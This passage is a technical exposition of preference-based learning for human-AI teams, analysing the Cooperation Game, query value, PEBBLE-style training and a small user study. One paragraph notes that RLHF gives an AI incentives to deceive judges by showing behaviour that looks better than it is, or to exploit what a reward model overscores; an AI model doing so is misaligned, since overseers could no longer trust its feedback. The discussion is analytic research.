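Before the game starts, the human fixes the reward and uses what they know about the AI's abilities to work out which policy pairs would be acceptable. The definition sets no threshold for what counts as acceptable. If the human in the kitchen accepts any pair that earns at least 8, the acceptable pairs are TP and FO. These are easy to find in the table, but in the peg task the human would have to plan the movements of two arms at once, and a real person might come up with only one pair.

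Once the game starts, the human follows their half of an acceptable pair. The AI also shows them two segments at a time, and they label which is better.

Bhambri and colleagues describe two standards for these labels. The human is supposed to consult the reward function, but also to prefer the segment in which both players act as the human had planned. Their definition assumes, for simplicity, that only one pair is acceptable. If that is also the best pair, the two standards should usually agree. They can conflict when the human has settled on a worse pair. Suppose the human always fetches, expects the AI to load onions, and is asked to compare TP with FO. The human would choose TP based on reward, since 10 is more than 8, but FO based on the plan.

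Either answer can lead the AI to the right action. If the labels follow the reward and the AI knows that this human fetches, it will load onions, because FO earns 8 and FP only 4. If the labels follow the plan, the AI will also load onions, but it will have learned a false reward that rates FO above TP, so it won't discover that the team could earn 2 more by changing the plan.

At first the AI acts at random because it doesn't know what the reward is. It never receives samples of the true reward from the environment. Instead, it stores segments containing the states and both players' actions, picks pairs of segments, and asks the human to compare them. It then fits a reward model to the answers and updates its policy to increase the reward that model predicts.

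The queries the AI can make depend on what the human does. If the human always fetches, an AI acting randomly in the kitchen produces FP and FO about equally often but never TP. The AI can therefore learn from stored segments that loading onions is better than passing a bowl, but it can't ask about TP, the best outcome in the table. To do that, it would have to make up a segment with an imagined human action, as in the peg example.

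### Who sees what

The Cooperation Game differs from the assistance games mainly in the players' information. The table includes the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which they call an online assistance game.

| | Assistance game (CIRL) | Online assistance game | Cooperation Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward function | The human learns θ at the start | The human sees a new θ each round | The human sets it |
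| Starting probabilities for θ | Both players know them | None | None |
| The human's actions | The AI sees each one after the step | The AI sees each one before it responds | The AI may see all, some or none during training |
| The reward earned | The AI can't use it | The AI sees it after each round | The AI never sees it |
| Questions to the human | Possible if they are among the robot's actions | None | The AI sees which segment the human chose |
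| What the AI's policy can depend on | All past states and actions | The human's action in this round | The current state |

A reward and a comparison give the AI different information. In the online game, if the AI loads onions and gets a reward of 8, it learns exactly what that was worth, but not what passing a bowl would have earned. When the AI in the Cooperation Game asks about FO and FP, it learns which is better, but not by how much or whether either is good.

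### Whether it is a special case

Bhambri and colleagues define their Cooperation Game as a special case of the assistance game. A special case must meet all the conditions of the general definition, and the Cooperation Game doesn't.

The Cooperation Game has no prior, meaning a set of possible values of θ with a probability for each. Without one, we cannot average the return over θ or apply Bayes' rule. A prior is easy to add to the formal definition by listing some reward functions and giving each a probability.

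The questions are a bigger problem. An assistance game can include questions only as actions of the robot. In the kitchen, Aᴿ contains P and O but not "ask whether FO is better than FP", and Aᴴ contains no answers, so the players exchange questions and answers outside the game. An AI that plays the game as defined therefore can't decide whether asking is a better use of the next minute than loading onions.

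The restriction on policies is also a problem when the AI is still learning the reward. In the general definition, a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Bhambri and colleagues let both policies depend only on the current state, which assumes that the best policy pair needs nothing more. This is correct if both players know the reward. But if the AI is learning it by asking the human questions, the kitchen looks the same before and after an answer, so a policy that depends only on the state of the kitchen can't use what the answer revealed.

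The best policy pair in an assistance game avoids this because it also depends on the AI's belief about θ, which changes with the evidence. In the Cooperation Game, the training program has to keep track of the evidence instead. It collects the answers and replaces the AI's policy with a better one from time to time. Each policy is a fixed rule, so learning happens only when the program replaces one policy with the next.

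The human also loses the ability to decide how to teach the robot. In an assistance game, they can choose an action because of what the robot will learn from it, like the cook who starts with tomatoes to signal that the dish is soup. In the Cooperation Game, the reward determines the human's answers, perhaps with some random error, and their actions follow a policy that they worked out beforehand.

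Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with an earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014), in which an assistant helps someone whose goal is hidden and treats that person as part of its environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered it crucial to treat the person as a player, because only a player has an incentive to teach. By this standard, the Cooperation Game is closer to the older model because only the AI adapts during training, even though the game is defined with two players.

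### Questions and answers as moves

The claim can be made true by putting the questions into the game. Besides the prior, this takes four changes:

1. Give the AI an extra action for every question it could ask. The small kitchen has four outcomes, so there are six pairs to compare.
2. Give the human two extra actions, "the first is better" and "the second is better".
3. Add the open question to the state, so that the human can answer it in the next step. The kitchen stands still in the meantime.
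4. Subtract a cost from the shared reward for each question, since answering takes up the human's time, and let policies depend on the past.

The result meets the full definition of an assistance game. θ is still the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't, so the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applies, and the AI needs to track only the current state, which now includes any unanswered query, and its belief about θ.

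The AI's problem depends on how the human answers queries. If the answers follow a fixed formula such as the Bradley-Terry model, and the human's other actions also follow a fixed policy, the human is again part of the environment, so the AI faces a POMDP. If the human is free to choose the answers, the most accurate answer isn't always the most useful.

A change to the paperclip example shows this. Suppose the robot asks the human whether they would rather have two staples or two paperclips, instead of watching them make something. It also accepts "equally good" as an answer, as Christiano and colleagues did. Let θ be 0.49 again, so that staples are worth slightly more. The accurate answer is "staples", which leads the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.90. If the human says "equally good" instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

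The inaccurate answer is better when 90 staples and 90 paperclips would each be worth less than 50, which is the case for θ between 4/9 and 5/9. A reward model that treated the answer as accurate would learn that staples and paperclips are worth the same. This is slightly wrong, but the human gets more of what they want. In the Cooperation Game, the human has to say "staples".

Making the AI's questions part of a common-payoff game also affects its reasons for asking them. Laidlaw and colleagues count incentives for deception among the main drawbacks of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on human judgements when the AI is a chatbot. An AI that gains from favourable judgements can gain from showing people behaviour that looks better than it is. In the extended game, the payoff is the true reward, so a misleading video gains the AI nothing and makes the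 human's answer less useful to it. This argument assumes that the AI maximizes the expected true reward. An AI trained on a fitted reward model can still gain from anything that the model scores too highly.

### What a question is worth

Once a question carries a penalty, the AI can work out whether to ask it. Suppose the AI knows that the human always fetches the bowl, but doesn't know whether the human would rather have the next soup started or a spare bowl ready. It considers the two equally likely.

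| | Human wants the next soup started | Human wants a spare bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI loads onions (FO) | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| AI passes a bowl (FP) | 4 | 6 | 5 |

If the AI acts without asking, it earns 5 on average whatever it does. If it first asks the human to compare FO with FP and the answer is always right, it earns 8 half the time and 6 half the time, or 7 on average, so a perfect answer is worth 2.

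Under the Bradley-Terry model, the human sometimes gives the wrong answer. The two outcomes differ by 4 in either case, so the probability of the right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.982.

A wrong answer leads to a payoff of 4 or 2, which is 3 on average. The expected payoff with one question is therefore

0.982 × 7 + 0.018 × 3 = 6.93,

and the AI should ask if the question costs less than 1.93.

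Asking takes time, even if it carries no separate penalty. If the question and the answer each take one step and γ is 0.9, the discounted payoff is 6.93 × 0.81, or about 5.61, still more than 5. If the exchange took four steps, the payoff would fall to 4.55, and the AI should act without asking.

A question is worth less if the AI already has a good idea of the answer. If it is 90% sure that the human wants the next soup started, it can expect 7.4 from loading onions, and the same question adds only 0.33. If it is more than 98.2% sure, the question is worth nothing, because the AI would still think loading onions was the better choice even if the answer suggested otherwise.

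This also means there is no point in asking the same question exactly twice. After one answer, the AI is 98.2% sure. If the second answer agrees, the AI's action doesn't change. If it disagrees, the AI is back to even odds and can expect 5 from either action. It would need a third answer to break the tie, and the two extra questions together would add only 0.07. This assumes that the human's mistakes are independent, so that someone who misread the first video is no more likely to misread it again.

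The figure of 98.2% depends on the units of the reward. If all the payoffs were a tenth as large and nothing else about the kitchen changed, the difference between the two outcomes would be 0.4, and the human would give the right answer only 60% of the time. The question would then be worth about 0.04, a fifth of the value of a perfect answer (0.2) instead of nearly all of it. To calculate the value of a question, the AI therefore has to know how reliably this person tells better from worse, as well as what they might want.

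The value of a query also depends on whether the answer could change what the AI does. Suppose the AI doesn't know whether TP is worth 10 or 20. This human always fetches, so the AI will never see a TP outcome and the answer has no value, although an agent trying to learn the whole reward function would have a reason to ask. *Zero-shot* assistance, in which an assistant helps people it has no experience with, uses the same principle. The assistant in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives people advice instead of acting for them, and it learns about them as it advises in order to reduce the uncertainty that affects its own decisions.

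Rohin Shah and colleagues made the general case for combining learning and acting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Shah said on the podcast TalkRL that the idea wasn't new, and that the paper explained the appeal of existing models, including the assistance game and the model of Fern and colleagues. He contrasted them with a system of two separate modules, one that works out what people want and another that does it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues summarize the result as showing that an assistant that combines learning and acting can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning.

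If the combined kind finds its best policy, it can't do worse than the two-module approach, because it could always ask all its questions first and then act. A variation on the kitchen example shows how it can do better. Suppose that a different person cooks each day, that each question lowers the reward by 1 and is always answered correctly, and that on half the days there are no onions, so the AI can only pass bowls.

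| When the AI asks | Days with onions | Days without onions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Every day, before it looks at the kitchen | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Only after it has seen that there are onions | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

On days without onions, the answer can't change what the AI does, so asking lowers the payoff by 1 for no benefit. An AI that has to finish its questions before it enters the kitchen does no better than one that never asks.

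The advantage shrinks if the partner stays the same. If the AI makes 100 soups with one person whose preferences don't change, a single answer can improve all of them, and it hardly matters if the AI asks a little too early. The same is true of the Cooperation Game when training and use involve the same human. Separating learning from acting also makes the problem much easier to solve. In the small kitchen, the AI's belief is one number, but in the peg task the belief would have to cover every way the human might want the plate to move, and the AI would have to plan for how each possible answer could change that belief. Bhambri and colleagues avoid this by fitting a reward model and training a policy on it, which lets them use existing preference-learning algorithms in driving and locomotion tasks with continuous movement.

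## How comparisons are turned into a policy for the AI

To train the AI in the Cooperation Game, Bhambri and colleagues adapted a single-agent method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in *PEBBLE* (2021). In their version, Algorithm 1, the human acts in the game as well as judging.

### The training loop

A training program goes through these steps:

1. Let the AI explore, and store what happens.
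2. At the start of each episode, pick one of the policies that the human is willing to follow.
3. At regular intervals, pick pairs of stored segments and ask the human which is better.
4. Fit the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
5. Use the new reward model to recalculate the reward of every stored step.
6. Let both players act, store the new steps, and improve the AI's policy.

Steps 2 to 6 then repeat until training ends.

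Exploration comes first because an untrained AI moves at random, and a person can't say much about which of two clips of random movement is better. PEBBLE therefore rewards the AI for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance from the current state to one of its nearest neighbours among the stored states. A distance of 2 gives a reward of 0.69 and a distance of 0.5 gives −0.69, so the AI moves away from familiar states. Algorithm 1 includes the same phase but doesn't specify what the human does during it. If the human stood still in a kitchen task, for example, the AI's exploration would never produce a handover.

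To choose queries, PEBBLE trains three reward models from different random starting points. It can pick pairs at random, pairs on which the three models disagree most, or, as it normally does, pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50%. In a test with a four-legged robot, the last two methods both worked better than random choice, but they made no difference on two easier tasks.

The program updates the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The critic estimates the return that will follow each action, and the actor shifts towards actions with high estimates. A bonus for randomness keeps the actor from settling on particular actions too early. SAC can learn from steps recorded under earlier policies, so it can reuse each step many times.

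This is also why the program has to recalculate the stored rewards. Suppose the first reward model gives 0.6 for passing a bowl, and after more answers this falls to −0.2. If the old steps kept their old rewards, the critic would keep learning that passing a bowl is good. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem with algorithms that learn only from recent experience, but those algorithms need far more experience to learn.

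Recalculation corrects the rewards in stored steps but does not update the human's actions. Each step still contains the action the human took at the time, or a random action if the AI had no access to the real one.

### What PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE each add

Bhambri and colleagues tested three versions of the loop. The first uses PEBBLE as described. In Lee and colleagues' earlier tests, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward in three simulated locomotion tasks. Christiano and colleagues' method, rebuilt with a newer learning algorithm, did not match the same algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. A program labelled these comparisons, but Lee and colleagues also gave labels themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Another robot, trained on a hand-written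 reward, got the top score by walking on one leg, and they taught it to use both with 200 comparisons.

The second version, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), adds two ways of getting more from each human answer. If the reward model is confident enough about an unlabelled pair, the program treats its prediction as a human answer. The program also cuts shorter clips out of labelled segments and assumes that the person's preference still holds. On one robot manipulation task, SURF reached a success rate of about 100% with a few hundred queries, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE.

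Both ideas carry some risk in a team. Park and colleagues required 99% or 99.9% confidence, but Bhambri and colleagues lowered this to 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 95% corresponds to a difference of 2.94 in total reward. Over a segment of 50 steps, that is only 0.06 per step on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that is slightly wrong at every step can therefore reach the threshold and train on its own mistakes. The cutting can also separate the two halves of a handover. If the human preferred a segment because they picked up the bowl the AI had passed, a shorter clip may show only the AI putting it down.

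The third version, RUNE, changes how the AI explores once it has begun to learn the reward. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for actions on which the reward models disagree:

reward used for training = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions.

Suppose all three models give action A a reward of 0.5, while they give action B 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. B has a lower average, 0.4, but a standard deviation of 0.24. With β at 0.5, B scores 0.52 and the AI tries it, which produces segments that the human can usefully judge. The program reduces β during training, and once β reaches 0.1, B scores 0.42 and the AI prefers A.

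On a robot door-unlocking task, RUNE raised the success rate from 0.64 to 0.80 with 2,500 queries. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the standard deviation across the five runs was at least 0.4 for both methods. Results on other manipulation tasks mostly favoured RUNE too. In team tests with a single, fully accessible human policy, Bhambri and colleagues compared RUNE with PEBBLE and SURF on four walking bodies, and RUNE did best on all four.

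*UBP2* (2026), also a single-agent method, still uses disagreement to guide exploration. The AI plans ahead using learned models of the reward, the environment and long-term value, and favours plans whose outcome is uncertain. For the reward, it counts only the uncertainty that more comparisons could remove. When the budget for comparisons runs out, the AI stops planning and switches to an ordinary policy.

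### The test tasks

Bhambri and colleagues built two groups of tasks. In the first, the human and the AI each drive a car on a three-lane highway. The AI starts behind the human and has to overtake, return to the human's lane and avoid other cars. The three versions of this task differ in which lane the human's car is in. The human prefers the AI to pass on a particular side.

In the version where the AI should use the far lane, it loses 1 point for driving alongside the human in the middle lane, gains 0.25 in the far lane, and gains 1 when it is back in front of the human. The AI can do this without help, so the highway tests don't require the players to cooperate.

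The second group does. It uses five simulated bodies that have to walk, run, hop or swim, with the joints divided between the players.

| Body | Human controls | AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | Right leg | Left leg |
| Hopper | Thigh | Lower leg and foot |
| Cheetah | Front joints | Back joints |
| Ant | Front left and back right legs | The other two legs |
| Swimmer | First joint | Second joint |

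Programs called oracles stood in for the human in both roles, acting and labelling. To make the acting oracle, the researchers trained SAC on the true reward as if one agent controlled everything, then used only its actions for the human's part. This guaranteed that a suitable partner existed, because the program's other actions went with the human's part. The labelling oracle always picked the segment with the higher total true reward, and chose at random if the totals were equal. Unlike a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model, it never made a mistake.

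| | Highway | Walking bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in total | 800 | 1,400 |
| Comparisons per session | 25 | 14 |
| Sessions | 32 | 100 |
| Steps between sessions | 500 | 10,000 |
| Steps per segment | 15 to 30, depending on the method | 50 |
| Exploration at the start | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps |

A hundred sessions, held every 10,000 steps, span a million steps. Christiano and colleagues collected 900 comparisons in under an hour, so a person could probably answer 1,400 in about an hour and a half. Acting in all million steps would be far more work.

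Each condition had three training runs, compared with ten in the PEBBLE experiments and five in the SURF and RUNE experiments. Three runs are enough to show a large difference between conditions, but a small difference between two methods could be due to chance.

### Which player earned the reward

A label records which segment was better for the team, but not which player made it better. In the small kitchen from the previous section, the human either takes a passed bowl (T) or fetches one (F), while the AI either passes a bowl (P) or loads onions (O). TP is worth 10, FO 8, FP 4 and TO 0.

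Suppose the reward model's input includes the AI's action and the state of the kitchen before the choice, but not the human's action. TP and FP then produce identical inputs, so the model predicts equal rewards for them and gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 whatever the label, and no adjustment to the model can reduce it.

The other comparisons can mislead the model. There are four ways to compare an outcome in which the AI passes a bowl with one in which it loads onions. Passing wins in three (TP against TO, TP against FO, and FP against TO) and loses in one (FP against FO). If all four are equally common, the model learns a 75% probability that passing is better. An AI trained on this model always passes a bowl, even when the human fetches their own, in which case the team earns 4 instead of 8. More labels don't correct this, because they only make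 the 75% estimate more precise.

The model's inability to distinguish TP from FP also affects the choice of queries. PEBBLE looks for pairs with a prediction near 50%, since these are normally the most informative. The prediction for TP against FP always stays at exactly 50%, so PEBBLE could keep selecting that pair without learning anything. Choosing pairs for which the reward models' predictions differ would avoid this, because all three would predict 50% for TP against FP.

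If the human always fetches, the difficulty goes away, because the only possible outcomes, FP and FO, differ in the AI's action.

It is unclear whether the reward model of Bhambri and colleagues takes the human's action as input. In their definition of the game, the reward depends on the state and both players' actions. But they describe the model's input only as a "(state, action) tuple" and say that the single-agent architecture needed no change, which could mean that they included both actions or that they left out the human's. Algorithm 1 stores the human's action with each step but writes the predicted reward as a function of the state alone. This notation doesn't show that the human's action was left out, because the PEBBLE pseudocode uses the same shorthand even though its model also takes the action as input.

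Leaving out the human's action would probably do less harm in these tests than in the small kitchen. The highway reward depends only on the cars' positions, which are part of the state. In the walking tasks, the state includes the whole body's motion, so a 50-step segment contains plenty of evidence of what the human did. A longer recording from the kitchen would likewise show the human carrying the passed bowl. The model would still miss anything that affects the reward without changing the state, such as the small effort penalty that these walking tasks normally include, which also covers the human's joints.

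### Giving each player a share

A model that scores the players separately and adds the scores can't represent how their actions work together. It gives the human one number for T and another for F, and the AI one for P and another for O. This model can distinguish TP from FP, but its values for TP and FO must have the same sum as its values for TO and FP, whereas the true sums are 18 and 4. Fitting it to the payoffs by least squares, with all four outcomes equally common, gives the following values.

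| Outcome | True payoff | Sum of separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| TP | 10 | 6.5 |
| TO | 0 | 3.5 |
| FP | 4 | 7.5 |
| FO | 8 | 4.5 |

The model ranks FP first because fetching and passing a bowl are each slightly better on average, even though the AI's trip is wasted when the two are combined. Methods for learning a team's reward therefore have to let the value of one player's action depend on what the others do.

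In *Decoding Global Preferences* (2024), Zhu, Qiu and colleagues used a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to learn a reward from comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model normally adds up a segment's rewards with equal weight, and each reward depends only on the current step. *Preference Transformer* (2023) had already relaxed both assumptions for a single agent by letting the reward depend on earlier events and giving some moments more weight, since a person may judge a whole clip by one dropped plate. Zhu and colleagues' network also models dependencies between teammates. They report large improvements on cooperative tasks and a learned reward close to the one experts had written. The teammates are all AI agents, and the human's only role is to judge.

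The model has to divide reward among moments as well as teammates, because each label applies to a whole segment. If ten steps are worth 10 in total, the model makes the same prediction whether it gives each step 1 or puts all 10 on the last step. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary fitting tended to produce such spikes, which are hard for the agents to learn from, and added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring steps. This penalty spreads reward across steps, whereas a transformer can concentrate it on a single moment, such as the dropped plate. Which works better presumably depends on whether the person was judging a single event or the general quality of the movement.

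Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, do without a separate reward model. They argue that learning a reward first and a policy afterwards takes a large number of comparisons, and that the policy suffers if the two stages don't fit together. Their method learns Q, the value of an action together with everything that follows it. The reward can be worked out from this:

reward = Q − γ × value of the next state.

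The reward for an action equals its value, Q, minus the next state's value multiplied by the discount factor γ. If both values are 10 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 1. Bui and colleagues substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit Q directly to the preference labels.

The team's Q is a weighted sum of the individual agents' values. The weights depend on what all the agents see and do, so the sum can fit the kitchen payoffs, which a sum with fixed weights can't. Each agent imitates its own recorded actions, with more emphasis on those that were part of a good joint action. An agent that made a useless move while its teammates won the game can still get some credit, but the same move will usually appear in recordings where the team lost too.

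The tests used battles from the computer game StarCraft II and some of the simulated bodies from the Cooperation Game, again with the joints divided up. Each StarCraft task had 2,000 labelled pairs, and each body had 1,000. The table shows the percentage of battles won and the return for the two bodies.

| Task | Imitating the preferred recordings | Reward model first, then policy | Q with equal weights | O-MAPL |
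|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2 units against 64 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 71.1 | 74.4 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 89.3 | 49.0 | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| StarCraft, 10 Protoss units a side | 38.7 | 40.6 | 47.9 | 53.7 |
| Hopper | 808 | 890 | 847 | 1,114 |
| Cheetah | 4,120 | 4,234 | 4,288 | 4,382 |

In these three battles, most of the improvement over the two-stage method comes from skipping the reward model, and the learned weights add less. On the hopper, all of the improvement comes from the weights. Standard deviations are above 20 points for two of the three battles, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

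*O-MAPL* used no human teammates or judges. The labels in the table came from a rule that preferred recordings of better-trained teams. In a second test, the language model GPT-4o compared descriptions of the StarCraft battles, and most win rates rose. For example, the win rate in the battle with ten Protoss units on each side rose from 53.7% to 61.1%. The method trains a policy for every member of the team. To use it with a person, one could keep only the AI's policy, but the person might not behave like the partner the AI trained with.

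*Learning Preferences without Interaction for Cooperative AI*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, is closer to the Cooperation Game because the AI's eventual partner is a human with their own preferences. It assumes that people will give a small amount of feedback in advance but won't be available during training. This creates a mismatch between the behaviour people have judged and the behaviour the AI produces as it learns. Training therefore alternates between learning from the stored preferences and practising in simulation, so that the AI doesn't lose its ability to work with different partners. In tests based on the cooking game Overcooked, the AI performed well across several styles of preference. The human is a teammate when the AI is in use, but doesn't act or answer new questions during training, whereas Algorithm 1 needs a human to do both.

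### Which comparisons the data must include

The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of players, so nobody can label them all. Zhang and colleagues studied which behaviours a fixed set of comparisons must include for the players to find a Nash equilibrium. In their model, the players can have different rewards, and each player's preferences are labelled separately.

They proved that the data must cover more than the equilibrium itself. In the kitchen, FO is an equilibrium, but recordings of FO alone can't show this because neither player ever tries anything else. It is enough to also cover every change that one player could make alone, here FP and TO, because the labels then show that FO is better than both. With two players and ten actions each, this means covering 19 of the 100 joint actions, and with three players, 28 of the 1,000.

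The drawback of this saving is that TP never appears in these data, so the players can settle on FO and earn 8 without discovering that they could earn 10.

The negative result applies to games in general, including those where the players' interests conflict. If the players share a payoff and one program controls them all, the team can be treated as a single agent, which earlier work had shown needs data covering only the best policy. The same is true of an AI whose partner's policy is fixed. The task is harder when the human might act in several ways, because the AI needs a good response to each.

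It also matters which recordings the human compares. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with data that someone may have tampered with, sets out two requirements. The recordings must show what the players' actions lead to, and the differences between the compared recordings must reveal the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs only the first, because its recordings include the rewards.

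In the kitchen example, data can meet the first requirement but fail the second. Suppose the human compares only TP with TO and FP with FO. All four outcomes are in the data, and the AI can learn to pass a bowl if the human takes one and load onions if the human fetches. But no chain of comparisons connects TP with FO, so the AI can't tell which of the two the team should aim for.

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory in Overcooked and in three simpler simulated tasks. Adding recordings of trivial behaviour to expert play improved the results considerably, and more varied data made them more consistent. In Algorithm 1, the AI produces plenty of poor behaviour while learning. The human's recorded behaviour varies much less, because the human chooses only from the policies they are willing to follow.

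## How many ways of working the human accepts

Human Flexibility is the number of policies the human is willing to follow. Bhambri and colleagues derive it from the list of acceptable policy pairs that the human draws up before the game starts. In the small kitchen, a person who accepts both TP and FO has a flexibility of two, because they are willing to take a bowl that the AI passes or to fetch one. A person who always fetches and doesn't mind what the AI does accepts both FO and FP, but has a flexibility of one, the lowest possible, because the human does the same thing in both pairs.

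Definition 4.2 in the revised version contains a slip. It calls a human "ε-H-flexible" if they have ε − 1 policies, so a human with one policy would have an ε of 2. The accompanying text gives such a human an ε of 0, which by the formula would mean they had −1 policies. Definition 4.4, which covers the special case called Specified Orchestration, gives the same human an ε of 1. The simplest repair is to let ε be the number of policies, which agrees with Definition 4.4 and with a remark in the text that a human with an ε above 1 has a choice to make.

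### Suiting every policy or only one

When the human has several policies, Bhambri and colleagues require the AI to work well with all of them, as earlier researchers did when they trained an AI for many partners. They mention that it could instead work well with some of them, or at least one.

Each policy the human adds makes it harder for the AI to suit all of them and easier to suit at least one. Suppose again that the human in the kitchen accepts any outcome worth at least 8. Passing a bowl earns 10 if the human takes it but only 4 if the human fetches. Loading onions earns 8 if the human fetches and nothing if the human waits for a bowl. Neither action suits both policies, but each suits one. An AI that suits only one policy depends on the human choosing it, so the human has to find out what the AI will do.

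How much the team earns depends on who chooses first and what the other player can see.

| How the players choose | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The human always takes a bowl, and the AI passes one | 10 |
| The human always fetches, and the AI loads onions | 8 |
| The human picks at random, and the AI can't tell which | 7 |
| The human picks at random, and the AI sees the choice first | 9 |
| The AI always passes, and the human sees this and takes the bowl | 10 |

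In the third row, the AI's best choice is to pass, which earns 10 half the time and 4 the other half. Loading onions would earn only 4 on average. In the fourth row, the AI earns the most it can with whichever policy the human picked. The average is below 10 only because the human sometimes picks fetching, which is the worse policy.

Suppose the human takes a bowl with probability q and the AI can't tell whether they will. On average, passing earns 4 + 6q and loading earns 8 − 8q. The worst case is when q is 2/7, rather than 1/2, because the two actions are then equal and the team earns about 5.7 on average whatever the AI does. If the human kept to either policy, the team could earn at least 8.

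The AI may have to wait to see what the human is doing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a one-step delay reduces the average payoff from 9 to 8.1, and a two-step delay reduces it to 7.29. Both are better than the 7 the AI earns by guessing immediately. A three-step delay reduces the payoff to 6.56, so the AI should guess instead of waiting.

Flexibility therefore hurts an AI that can't respond to the human's choice, but it doesn't necessarily hurt one that can. It can help when the human responds to the AI's choice, as in the last row of the table. Human Flexibility is only a count of policies, so it doesn't distinguish these cases.

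### Three human policies in simulation

Bhambri and colleagues tested flexibility in the highway tasks and with the simulated cheetah. At the start of each episode, the training program randomly picked one of three policies for the human and used it for the whole episode. The AI had full access to the human's actions during training.

Returns were lower than with a single human policy. They fell most for the cheetah, which, unlike the highway tasks, requires the players to cooperate. The learning curves, averaged over three runs, are good evidence that returns fall, but not of how far they would fall in another task.

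Bhambri and colleagues conclude that having several policies interferes with learning the reward. The returns alone can't establish this, because the difficulty of suiting several policies at once can lower them even when the AI knows the reward. In the kitchen, the average payoff falls from 10 to 7 even though the AI knows every number in the table. The program that labelled the segments also used the same true reward whichever policy the human was following, so its answers didn't become less consistent. Training the AI on the true reward with the same three policies would separate the two effects, since any remaining loss would come from the difficulty of suiting all three at once.

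They also say that both working out several policies and giving feedback is mentally demanding for a person. This is plausible, but the simulation involved no people.

### Twenty people in a kitchen

Bhambri and colleagues studied how flexibility affects people in 20 participants with an average age of 35. The participants watched videos of different ways to share the work and practised the controls. Each then made onion soup alongside a program called the Helper Agent.

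In the adaptive condition, participants could choose any available action. They were told that the helper was carrying out certain actions and that they should adapt to it. In the rigid condition, which represents Specified Orchestration, the helper followed a fixed plan and participants also received a plan. They were asked to stick to it, and the interface highlighted their next action in red.

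People in the adaptive condition were asked to adapt, but only 6 of the 20 took the bowl from the passing station, and only 2 of those finished the task. Another 10 fetched a bowl from their own dispenser, and all of them finished. Bhambri and colleagues infer that people prefer their own strategy and are better off keeping to it.

That leaves four people unaccounted for. Among the other 16, a difference as large as 2 out of 6 against 10 out of 10 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the missing four also kept to their own strategy and failed, the comparison becomes 2 out of 6 against 10 out of 14, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. People also chose whether to adapt, so those who tried the passing station may have been the ones already unsure what to do.

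The rigid condition was faster on every measure, but the reported times don't agree with each other.

| Measure | Adaptive | Rigid |
|---|---|---|
| From first to last action | 93 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Whole session, as given in the text | 121 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Whole session, as given in the results table | 112 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Active session, without reading instructions | 82 seconds | 52 seconds |

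The difference was significant for the whole session (p = 0.043) and for the active session (p = 0.030). However, there are two versions of the session time, and the 93 seconds between the first and last action in the adaptive condition is longer than the active session that should contain it. The direction of the difference is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

Participants then compared the two conditions on a scale from 1 (most in the adaptive condition) to 7 (most in the rigid condition), with 4 meaning equal.

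| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Mental demand of the whole task | 3.10 |
| Mental demand of working out one's own actions | 3.05 |
| Mental demand of predicting the helper | 3.30 |
| Time pressure | 3.25 |
| Frustration and stress | 3.35 |
| Efficiency in completing the task | 3.95 |
| Efficiency in cooperating | 4.40 |
| Efficiency in predicting the helper | 4.65 |

People found the adaptive condition more demanding, but every average was within one point of the middle of the scale. Bhambri and colleagues report that people felt more efficient in the rigid condition, but the average of 3.95 indicates practically no difference. On a separate five-point scale, frustration ranged from 2.75 to 3.0 in the adaptive condition and from 2.2 to 2.7 in the rigid one.

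The bigger problem is that the rigid condition showed people their next move in red. They didn't have to plan, so they should be faster and less tired whether or not having only one policy helps. A fairer comparison would let people choose their own plan and keep to it without highlighting. The questionnaire also calls the adaptive condition Case 1 and the rigid one Case 2. If everyone played them in that order, practice could explain part of the improvement.

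The study also didn't test the Cooperation Game, since nobody compared segments and the helper didn't learn a reward. In the game, the AI learns to fit in with a plan the human has settled on, whereas in the study's adaptive condition the person had to fit in with the helper. The study gives some reason to think that people find this tiring, which matters for deciding how much each side should adapt, but it doesn't show that an AI learns better from a person with one policy.

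### Who should adapt

Bhambri and colleagues argue that if the AI doesn't find a policy the human considers acceptable, either the team does badly or the human has to adapt, which can be worse than having the AI adapt. They modelled their kitchen on the version of the game Overcooked in an earlier study, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which shows what happens when the AI leaves the adapting to people. That study compared agents trained only with other AI agents with one trained with a program that imitated recorded human players. The first group included an agent trained by self-play, which means it practised with copies of itself.

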